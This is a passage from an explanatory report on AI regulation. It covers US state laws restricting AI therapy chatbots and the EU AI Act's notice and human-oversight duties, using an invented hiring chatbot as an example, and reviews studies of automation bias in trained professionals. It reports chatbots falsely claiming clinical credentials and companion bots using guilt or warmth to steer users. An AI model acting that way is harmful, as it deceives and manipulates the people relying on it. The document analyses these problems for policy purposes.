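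The bill that created these rules also offers suppliers a legal defence that resembles Dennett's limits list. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a supplier accused of breaking the state's professional licensing law can defend itself by showing that it filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must state the chatbot's "abilities and limitations", identify foreseeable harms, and describe how licensed therapists took part in development and how the supplier makes sure users understand the limitations.

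But a supplier that doesn't want the defence need not write this list. Aldhalimi adds that the law does not define meaningful involvement by therapists, so a company could satisfy that part with very little. Utah rewards companies that disclose flaws, a different approach from the heavy penalties Dennett wanted for hiding them.

### The states that followed

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada and five states with newer laws: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Four of the newer laws took effect between June and August 2026, and Rhode Island's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

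Some state laws on AI therapy stop short of a ban. Tennessee forbids companies to represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional but does not forbid the chatbot itself, as National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* explains. Colorado also lets companies offer these chatbots, but it will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide the therapy. Tobey and colleagues include Delaware in their list of states restricting AI therapy, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* includes Idaho and notes that lawmakers are considering similar rules for nursing and legal services.

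The Chicago therapist would face different rules if she moved her practice.

| State | AI notes from a recorded session | AI draft of a treatment plan | AI reply at night, with no therapist involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Allowed with written consent | Allowed if she reviews and approves it | Forbidden |
| Nevada | Allowed if she checks their accuracy | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
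| Colorado | Allowed with written consent and review | Allowed if she reviews and approves it | Forbidden |
| Vermont | Allowed if she reviews and approves the service | Allowed if she reviews and approves it | Forbidden, with a possible exception for medical software she has prescribed |
| Utah | Not covered by the chatbot law | Not covered by the chatbot law | Allowed with an AI notice |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) would let an AI talk to a client only if the therapist took part in real time, so the AI could not cover for her overnight while she slept. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, cleared or approved. Illinois has no such exception,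 so its law treats FDA-vetted medical devices the same as unvetted apps.

In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on 30 September 2026 that would have kept companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. He called it overly broad but invited a narrower version. According to National Law Review, opponents had objected that clinicians would constantly have to review and approve routine AI activity.

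### Enforcement and company responses

The best-documented cases against chatbots that pose as clinicians come from states outside the seven and rest on older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over a chatbot named "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls it the first action of its kind by a state medical board. JCOTS also describes a Texas investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI misled consumers by marketing chatbots as mental health tools, and a Florida lawsuit accusing OpenAI of leading people to believe ChatGPT has clinical expertise.

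These cases are about false claims to be a doctor or to have a doctor's knowledge. If Pennsylvania wins, states may not need a new statute to stop a chatbot from calling itself a psychiatrist, but they would still need one to stop it from giving the same advice without the title.

Some companies left the market, and others changed their wording. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who tried to download Ash, an AI therapy app, got a message urging them to complain to their legislators. Illinois may therefore have lost an app built for mental health while keeping general chatbots that people use for the same purpose. Another company, Earkick, stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and called it a "chatbot for self care". The new label makes users less likely to mistake the chatbot for a clinician, but it does not make the chatbot's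 advice safer.

### A clinical licence is not Dennett's licence

To earn a licence, an Illinois therapist must show that she can treat people, but not that she can find an AI system's weaknesses. The act requires no training in using AI or in resisting its humanlike manner, so a licensed therapist who has barely used a chatbot may approve an AI-generated treatment plan.

Her clinical training would still help her find errors, and she would probably notice a plan that recommended the wrong treatment for panic attacks. But the system might write in the notes that the client "denies suicidal thoughts" when nobody asked him. Because that sentence is in good clinical style, she would know it was false only if she remembered the session. Dennett's exam would test whether she checks for such errors.

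In another survey by the American Psychological Association, 56% of 1,742 psychologists had used AI to assist their practice at least once in the previous year. Aldhalimi writes that clinicians are rarely trained on the tools, and that some may not know which AI features their clinic's record system has. Licensing boards may also lack the technical expertise to judge whether a therapist broke the law. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board describes a 54-page guidance letter on best practices from Utah's Office of AI Policy, which is the closest thing to a training curriculum, but therapists do not have to pass a test on it.

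Liability also works differently than in Dennett's scheme, where insurers press providers to reveal weaknesses. Illinois makes the therapist fully responsible for the output, so a company that sells an error-prone note-taking tool faces less risk under the act than the therapists who use it. Colorado's act at least does not make therapists liable for defects that are the developer's fault.

The ban on therapeutic communication serves one of Dennett's aims, because it keeps clients from hearing sympathy from a machine during therapy. It removes the machine from the conversation, so no one has to learn to resist it.

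### Quality, price and access under occupational licensing

Occupational licensing laws forbid people to do a job without the state's permission. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed studies that compared stricter with looser rules. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung later compared workers on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

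A study of nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) comes closest to the Illinois rule because it examines state limits on what they may do without a physician. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no effect on infant deaths or on malpractice insurance premiums, which should rise if patients suffer more harm.

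Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced deaths among mothers by about 7% between 1900 and 1940. Many midwives had no formal training at the time, so licensing could prevent dangerous practice. Nurse practitioners were already well trained, and physicians' control over them had little measurable effect. The case for a human gatekeeper in therapy therefore depends on whether a chatbot is more like an untrained midwife or a nurse practitioner.

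The effect on price could be much larger for AI than in any of these studies. They compare people with other people, who all need wages, whereas a chatbot costs very little for each extra user. Adding a therapist to every exchange would remove most of that saving. Access matters too, since about 40% of American adolescents who need mental health care receive none, according to Aldhalimi. The Reason Foundation, which generally opposes regulation, objects in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment.

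Licensed professions also benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Nevada's social workers' association, NASW-NV, says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for that state's law. The Illinois act's stated aims, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), include protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers. This is a reason to ask for evidence that the laws also protect clients, though it does not show that the laws are wrong.

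Supporters can answer that accountability and the risk of rare disasters matter more than average quality. A therapist owes her client a duty of care and must keep his secrets. If she ignores a threat of suicide, he or his family can sue her, and the state can revoke her licence, which a chatbot does not have. Studies of average prices and outcomes tend to miss rare disasters, and one flawed model could make the same mistake with thousands of people in a night. Using existing boards is also practical. Testimony to the Maine Legislature argued that it makes the rules clear to practitioners and avoids building a separate system.

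This is a strong argument for making somebody accountable, but not necessarily a therapist. A legislature could impose a duty of care on the provider, which is better placed than any therapist to fix a flawed model. The therapist's advantage is that she knows the client and can act during a crisis, for instance by calling his family. The law secures this benefit only if she sees what he has written.

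### What trials of therapy chatbots show

The best-known randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, built at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, and symptoms of anxiety fell by an average of 31% in those with anxiety. Depression improved by more than 0.8 standard deviations compared with the waiting list, which psychologists call a large effect.

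People on a waiting list get no treatment, so the trial cannot show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, so the trial did not test an unsupervised chatbot. They stepped in 28 times after Therabot had replied, 15 times because they were worried about a participant's safety, for example because of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. If all 28 interventions involved the 106 people in the first group, that is about one for every four users in a month. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 250,000 interventions a month, as well as staff to notice when they were necessary.

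Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) examined what human guidance adds to an older form of online therapy. They pooled trials of internet courses in cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Some participants worked through the course alone, and others had guidance from a person. At the end of treatment, those with guidance scored 0.8 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, but the researchers found no difference after six or 12 months. People with more severe depression benefited more from guidance, while those with very mild symptoms benefited little. The courses followed a fixed programme, so they could not make up a harmful reply as a chatbot can.

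These results support matching supervision to the patient's risk. Someone with mild symptoms might need only a therapist who reads flagged conversations the next morning, while someone who has recently been suicidal may need a person who can respond at once. Illinois forbids the AI to reply in either case. Its law also has no express exception for research, unlike Vermont's and Colorado's, so a university in Illinois would need legal advice before repeating the Therabot trial.

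To qualify for the legal defence that Utah offers, suppliers must describe tests to ensure that their chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist does. The Therabot trial did not make this comparison. A convincing test would randomly assign people to the chatbot or to a therapist, and would need many more than the trial's 210 participants to compare harms as rare as suicide attempts.

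## The European Union's AI Act: notices for the public, training for overseers

Illinois relied on licences that therapists already held, while the European Union makes employers in many fields responsible for training the people who oversee AI. Article 50(1) of its AI Act also requires a notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI, so the Act contains a mild form of both of Dennett's remedies. Articles 4, 14 and 26 concern the people who use AI at work, and the strictest of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

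The notice duty began on 2 August 2026. The duties for hiring systems were due to begin the same day, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the law's most consequential change. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products with their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

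An invented hiring assistant shows how the two parts of the Act fit together. A supermarket chain in Lyon advertises for a store manager and gets 300 applications. It uses a chatbot called Emma, which has a smiling portrait. Emma chats with every applicant, then ranks them for a recruiter named Hugo. "I loved hearing about your year in Lisbon!" it tells an applicant named Marta. Under the Act, the company that sells Emma is the "provider" and the supermarket chain that uses it is the "deployer". Hugo is an operator in Dennett's sense, although the Act uses that word for companies.

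### When it is obvious that Emma is AI

Article 50(1) requires the provider to design Emma so that applicants learn by the start of the conversation that they are interacting with an AI system. The provider can skip the notice if this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that resembles the average consumer in EU consumer law.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly. A provider must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not intend to reach. It must then assess whether an average member of that audience would have "almost no doubt" that they were dealing with AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can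 settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

Humanlike design makes the exception harder to use. The European Commission lists a human profile picture, a human-sounding voice and personalised conversation among the features that can make AI less obvious. Emma has a portrait and a chatty manner, and the applicants could include older people and people with disabilities, so its provider should give the notice. The provider may keep the portrait and the manner, because humanlike features count only as evidence that applicants might not realise Emma is an AI. Once the notice has told them, Article 50(1) places no further requirements on those features.

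Under the guidelines, AI counts as obvious in a coding tool sold only to professional developers, or in a single-player game character that every player can tell is AI. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify, and neither does a helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may mistake for a person's.

The wording of the notice matters too. The table applies the guidelines to five ways in which Emma's provider might try to comply.

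| What Marta could see | Would it be enough? |
| --- | --- |
| "Hi, I'm Emma, your hiring assistant!" | No, because an assistant could be a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No, because it does not identify Emma as one of them |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No, because it names a technology without explaining what that means for her |
| A sentence in the terms and conditions | No, because few applicants would read it |
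| "Hi, I'm Emma, an AI system" at the top of the chat | Probably, if it is easy to notice and understand |

Providers have no official template for this notice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that providers of chatbots choose their own way to comply with Article 50(1). The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The code covers machine-readable marks in generated content and labels on deepfakes and certain published texts, not this notice.

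A provider that gives no notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. Marta could therefore complain without showing that Emma's silence had injured her, which she would have to show if she sued under California's companion law.

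### Reminders, direct questions and "I missed you"

The European Commission thinks one prominent notice is usually enough, because people stop noticing a banner that appears all the time. It expects that periodic reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, such as those involving AI companions, children, users in distress, or advice about health or money. The woman with the companion app would therefore probably get reminders in Europe, though on no fixed schedule. Reminders would thus appear where dependence is most likely, but the guidelines do not discuss when they should pause, for example during a crisis.

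Providers must also make sure that a system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks or the conversation suggests that the user is confused. This would help someone like Mr Wongbandue, but the tests by Gausen and colleagues suggest that Emma's provider could not rely on one line of instructions to ensure disclosure.

Like the American notice rules, the European one does not cover a companion saying "I missed you", though another part of the Act might apply in an extreme case. Article 5, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that makes a user feel guilty for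 leaving might meet the first two conditions without causing harm that an authority could prove.

According to the guidelines, the notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. The experiments on labels give little reason to expect it to do so for people who already know they are talking to AI. It is more likely to help Marta, who might otherwise think that Emma was a person in the personnel department who liked her.

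### What Marta is told

Marta learns at the start of the chat that Emma is an AI system. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to tell her that Emma will also rank her. After that date, Article 26(11) will require the supermarket to tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help make a decision about her. The supermarket can include this in Emma's opening notice. A sensible employer would do so now, because knowing about the ranking is probably more useful to an applicant than knowing that Emma is an AI.

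If Marta is rejected and considers the decision harmful to her fundamental rights, health or safety, Article 86 gives her a right to a clear explanation of Emma's role and the main elements of the decision. Data protection law also helps her by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If Hugo always follows Emma's ranking, Marta could make the same argument against the supermarket.

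She could also lawfully miss the first notice, because Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction. It does not apply if Emma drafts the messages and Hugo properly reviews them and sends them himself. The European Commission adds that the possibility of human review is not enough. If an employer let Emma write to applicants under Hugo's name without his reviewing the messages, the provider's system would therefore be in breach.

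### What Hugo must learn

The Act approaches Hugo's training through three articles, which put different duties on different companies.

**Article 4** covers staff who work with any AI system, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Omnibus weakened this requirement, so companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic and stresses that the duty remains mandatory.

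Since the change, an inspector can mainly ask what the supermarket did to teach Hugo, whereas before the inspector could ask whether he knew enough. The measures must still take account of his experience, the setting in which he uses the system and the people he uses it on, so an hour-long video made for every employee would be weak evidence of compliance. But the Act's list of fines covers Articles 26 and 50 and leaves out Article 4, so any penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends on national law.

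**Article 14** applies to the provider of a high-risk system, which must build Emma so that a person can oversee it effectively. The design must enable Hugo to do five things:

- understand what Emma can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
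- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The second item is the part of the Act closest to Dennett's worry that even experts will defer to a machine. It requires that overseers be made aware of this tendency, which is easier than getting them to resist it. A provider could display "Remember that you may trust this ranking too much" above the list. Making Hugo record his own opinion of each application before he sees Emma's would probably help more, because he would then notice when they disagreed.

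**Article 26(2)** requires the supermarket, as deployer, to assign oversight of Emma to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this requirement from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, so the Omnibus did not remove it. It is now stricter than Article 4, which doesn't require the supermarket to guarantee anybody's general AI literacy.

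"Authority" and "support" may matter as much as training. If Hugo reads only Emma's top 20 applications, nobody checks the other 280, where most of the wrongly rejected applicants would be. Reading those at ten minutes each would take about 47 hours. A court could decide that necessary support includes enough working time to read a reasonable sample, but the Act doesn't specify how much time. Article 2 lets member states and collective agreements protect workers better than the Act does, so recruiters could also bargain for the time.

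| | Since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marta must learn | That Emma is an AI system | Also that the supermarket is using a high-risk system in a decision about her |
| Hugo must have | Some help from his employer to develop AI literacy, with no set level | Also the competence, training, authority and support to oversee Emma |
| Emma's provider must | Build in the notice | Also build Emma so that Hugo can understand, override and stop it |

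For 16 months, the Act gives job applicants the right to know that they are talking to AI but does not require recruiters who rely on that AI to be trained in how it can go wrong.

### What neither rule covers

Neither part of the Act covers Emma's friendliness. Some people confide in AI because they expect it not to judge them, but Emma's purpose is to judge applicants. If Emma warmly asks Marta how her year has been, Marta may mention that she spent much of it caring for her father. An employer that learned this might doubt her availability, and a system trained on that employer's past decisions might rate her as less available.

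The identity notice might even make Marta less careful, if she assumes that a machine has no opinion of her. The notice under Article 26(11) should correct that assumption, but it doesn't have to tell her which of her remarks affect her rank or that the provider designed the warm tone. No article requires a feature disclosure for Emma such as "This chat is friendly by design, and your answers count towards your ranking."

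The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. If Emma interviewed applicants by voice, it probably could not mark Marta down for sounding nervous, though it could still invite her to talk about her nerves.

Hugo's training has a corresponding gap, because it must cover automation bias but need not cover the influence of a humanlike machine. Suppose Emma adds a note to its ranking: "I have a really good feeling about Jonas." If Hugo only sees the list and the note, Article 50(1) does not apply to him, because he cannot interact with the system. If he can question Emma about the list, it does apply in principle. But the European Commission's examples of obvious AI include an internal assistant for properly trained, AI-literate staff, with human resources among its listed uses.

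Training can therefore remove the need for a notice. That is reasonable for disclosing that Emma is software, since Hugo already knows this. But he may still give Jonas the benefit of the doubt because of Emma's "good feeling", and he wouldn't learn from a notice or a required lesson that the phrase reflects only a high score.

### Dennett's scheme without the exam

The Act requires most of the list of limits that Dennett wants. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions that describe its capabilities, limitations and accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups. Emma's instructions might have to disclose that it is less accurate for applicants who write in a second language. The supermarket receives these instructions and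 must follow them when using Emma, but Marta does not receive them, though she would have good reason to read them.

But Hugo doesn't need a licence, and he doesn't have to pass an exam or post a bond. His employer, not the provider, arranges the training and decides whether he is competent, though an inspector may later ask about that decision. The supermarket has a motive to keep the training short, because it bought Emma to save Hugo time and a recruiter who questions Emma's rankings takes longer.

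Fines partly fill the role that Dennett gave to insurers. An authority can fine the supermarket for breaking Article 26, up to the same limits as for a missing notice. But the authority has to discover the breach first, whereas an insurer that expected to pay for Hugo's mistakes would want to examine his training before anything went wrong.

The employer's duty also has advantages over a licence. It covers many workplaces without an examination board, and the supermarket can train Hugo on Emma itself, while a state exam might use a system he will never see. A legislature could combine the two approaches by leaving training to employers and requiring them to report how many planted errors their overseers catch.

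### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules of this kind protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask.

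His second criticism is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. The supermarket's managers might reject Emma if it decided alone, because they know it sometimes ranks good applicants too low. When the provider points out that a trained recruiter makes the final decision, they stop worrying and buy it, even though Emma still has the same flaw.

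Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. If Emma penalises people for gaps in their careers and Hugo approves the list, the provider can reply that he was free to override Emma, and the supermarket can produce his training certificate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a failure he had little control over.

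Green was writing about government, where citizens usually cannot switch to another provider. His argument also applies fairly well to hiring, because an applicant can try other supermarkets but may meet the same flaw at each one if several chains use Emma.

The Act addresses the point about blame better than the point about legitimacy. It places duties on companies, and the European Commission does not treat employees who act under their employer's control as separate deployers under Article 50. If the same reading holds for Article 26, an authority would fine the supermarket, not Hugo, for poor oversight. The supermarket could still discipline him or name him to a journalist.

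Defenders of the Act's legitimacy can point out that oversight is one of several safeguards. The provider must also manage risks, check its data and achieve suitable accuracy, and Article 14 presents oversight mainly as a way to deal with the risks that remain. But providers of hiring systems normally assess their own compliance, so Emma can go on sale without any outside body confirming that recruiters can catch its mistakes.

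### Testing whether Hugo makes a difference

The best reply to Green is that oversight varies in quality, and that employers can measure and improve it. The Parliament Magazine article that called for mandatory oversight tests takes this view. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), agrees that the Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. He proposes that institutions plan for overseers to fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials they do not fully trust.

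The supermarket could easily test Hugo. It could prepare 100 pairs of applications, identical except for a two-year career gap in one of each pair, and add them to ordinary batches. It would then count how often Emma ranked the applicant with the gap much lower and how often Hugo corrected this. Other recruiters would assess the same applications without Emma. If Hugo corrected almost nothing, the supermarket could no longer present him as a safeguard. If he did worse than the recruiters who worked without Emma, it should stop showing him the ranking first, or stop using Emma.

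Such a test detects only the flaws that someone thought to plant. It also cannot show who would have been the best store manager, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. A paired test can still reveal unequal treatment without answering that question.

Green could accept all of this, since he does not want to abolish human oversight in every case. He wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and then submit both claims to public review. He and the Act's defenders disagree largely about what should happen while the evidence is missing. The Act lets the supermarket use Emma once the companies have met their duties on paper, while Green would make it wait for the evidence.

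For a hiring system, Green has the better argument. The test is a small burden compared with the harm to applicants, who cannot see the ranking and will rarely know they have grounds to complain. The postponement also gives employers until December 2027 to run the test, though neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires them to.

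## Studies of trained people who work with AI and robots

The EU's training duty and Dennett's licence both assume that people can learn to resist a machine's influence. An operator may need to resist both its bad advice and the urge to sympathise with it, and researchers mostly study the two separately.

### Experts and automation before chatbots

Much of the early research on bad advice from machines concerned aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed it in the journal *Human Factors*. They described complacency, or checking a machine too little, and found it mainly when several tasks competed for the operator's attention. They also described automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

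Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They traced both to attention. Some people never look at the information that would contradict the machine, and others look at it without taking it in. A rule that makes a recruiter open every application would therefore help only the first group.

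Doctors make the same errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, reports that clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and that patients received drugs they did not need in 10% of cases.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that compared doctors with different levels of experience. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

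| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Their experience was in reading mammograms rather than in resisting AI, so a licensing exam should probably start by testing whether the candidate can do the work without the machine. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because its ten correct suggestions taught the radiologists to trust the product. A course on the product's weaknesses would teach them to trust it less.

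### Letting trainees see the machine fail

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried such a course in 2008. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting the aid's advice.

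Participants who had seen failures checked significantly more, but still did not check everything they should have. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. This gives some support to Dennett's proposal that operators learn a system's weaknesses before they use it. But the experiment was small and did not cover months of work with an aid that was nearly always right.

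Simply telling people about a machine's failings has had worse results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some final-year high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then worked on maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

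Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar when they asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical tended to make them perform worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318. A course that taught operators only to be unsympathetic could easily have this effect.

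Seeing errors can also produce general distrust. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work on diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Using a tool less is reasonable when it fails half the time, but it does not mean that people got better at spotting its mistakes.

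The researchers had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. Failing at something easy is a useful clue that an AI system's abilities are uneven. If people don't notice such clues themselves, a course would have to point out which kinds of task the system gets wrong, as well as showing that it can fail.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), however, reports that teaching students about AI helped them better manage their use of a language model in a science task. But Dennett had in mind professionals who already know their field, not students.

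### The 2025 trial of trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, the study closest to Dennett's idea of licensed operators. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

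Twenty-two physicians received ChatGPT's own recommendations, which the researchers treated as free of errors. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
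| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, physicians with flawed advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% for those with sound advice. So the trained physicians were often right despite the flawed advice, but the errors still made them much less accurate. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may have avoided an error because they never saw it.

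The trial cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every physician had received it. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 participants had been trained.

The 2025 trial also had no group working without AI. A physician who recognized and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have had to solve the case alone, while physicians in the other group received a good answer. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A better trial would assign physicians to training or no training and, within each group, to sound advice, flawed advice or no advice.

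The cases were fictitious, and physicians may check more carefully when a real patient could be harmed. On the other hand, errors in half the cases would soon make an alert physician suspicious, whereas a good system at work might go weeks without a serious error.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that compared notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, a computer should have been able to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors kept their own judgement, but the comparison did not test what they would do with a wrong assessment.

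### Help on the screen and money at stake

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether extra information on the screen could help physicians who had already had AI training. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three other language models.

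Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. The light may have helped because it showed physicians which cases to check, which a general warning cannot do. In that respect it resembles the card that revealed a chatbot's exact aim in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

Operators may also come to trust the light too much. People inserted the errors in this trial, and other language models may detect those more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. An operator who had learned to check only the red cases would miss it, so a licensing exam should include some errors that the light marks green.

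Dennett also relied on money, since a bonded operator pays for her mistakes. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that gives a rough idea of the effect of financial pressure. The researchers deliberately chose an AI model that was usually wrong on their questions. Among people using the AI, paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. A pharmacist who could lose her savings and her licence has far more at stake than these participants did. Still, the result suggests that financial pressure is not enough if people cannot tell when they need to be careful.

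Training could make operators overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This is a correlation, so the knowledge may not have caused the overconfidence. An exam could check for overconfidence by asking candidates to estimate how many flaws they found before they see their results.

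### Bomb-disposal crews and their robots

The best-known study of trained people's feelings for machines is Julie Carpenter's doctoral research at the University of Washington, completed in 2013. She interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal personnel, who used remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives so that an explosion would hit the robot and not a person. The robots had tracks and a mechanical arm, and they did not speak or claim to feel anything.

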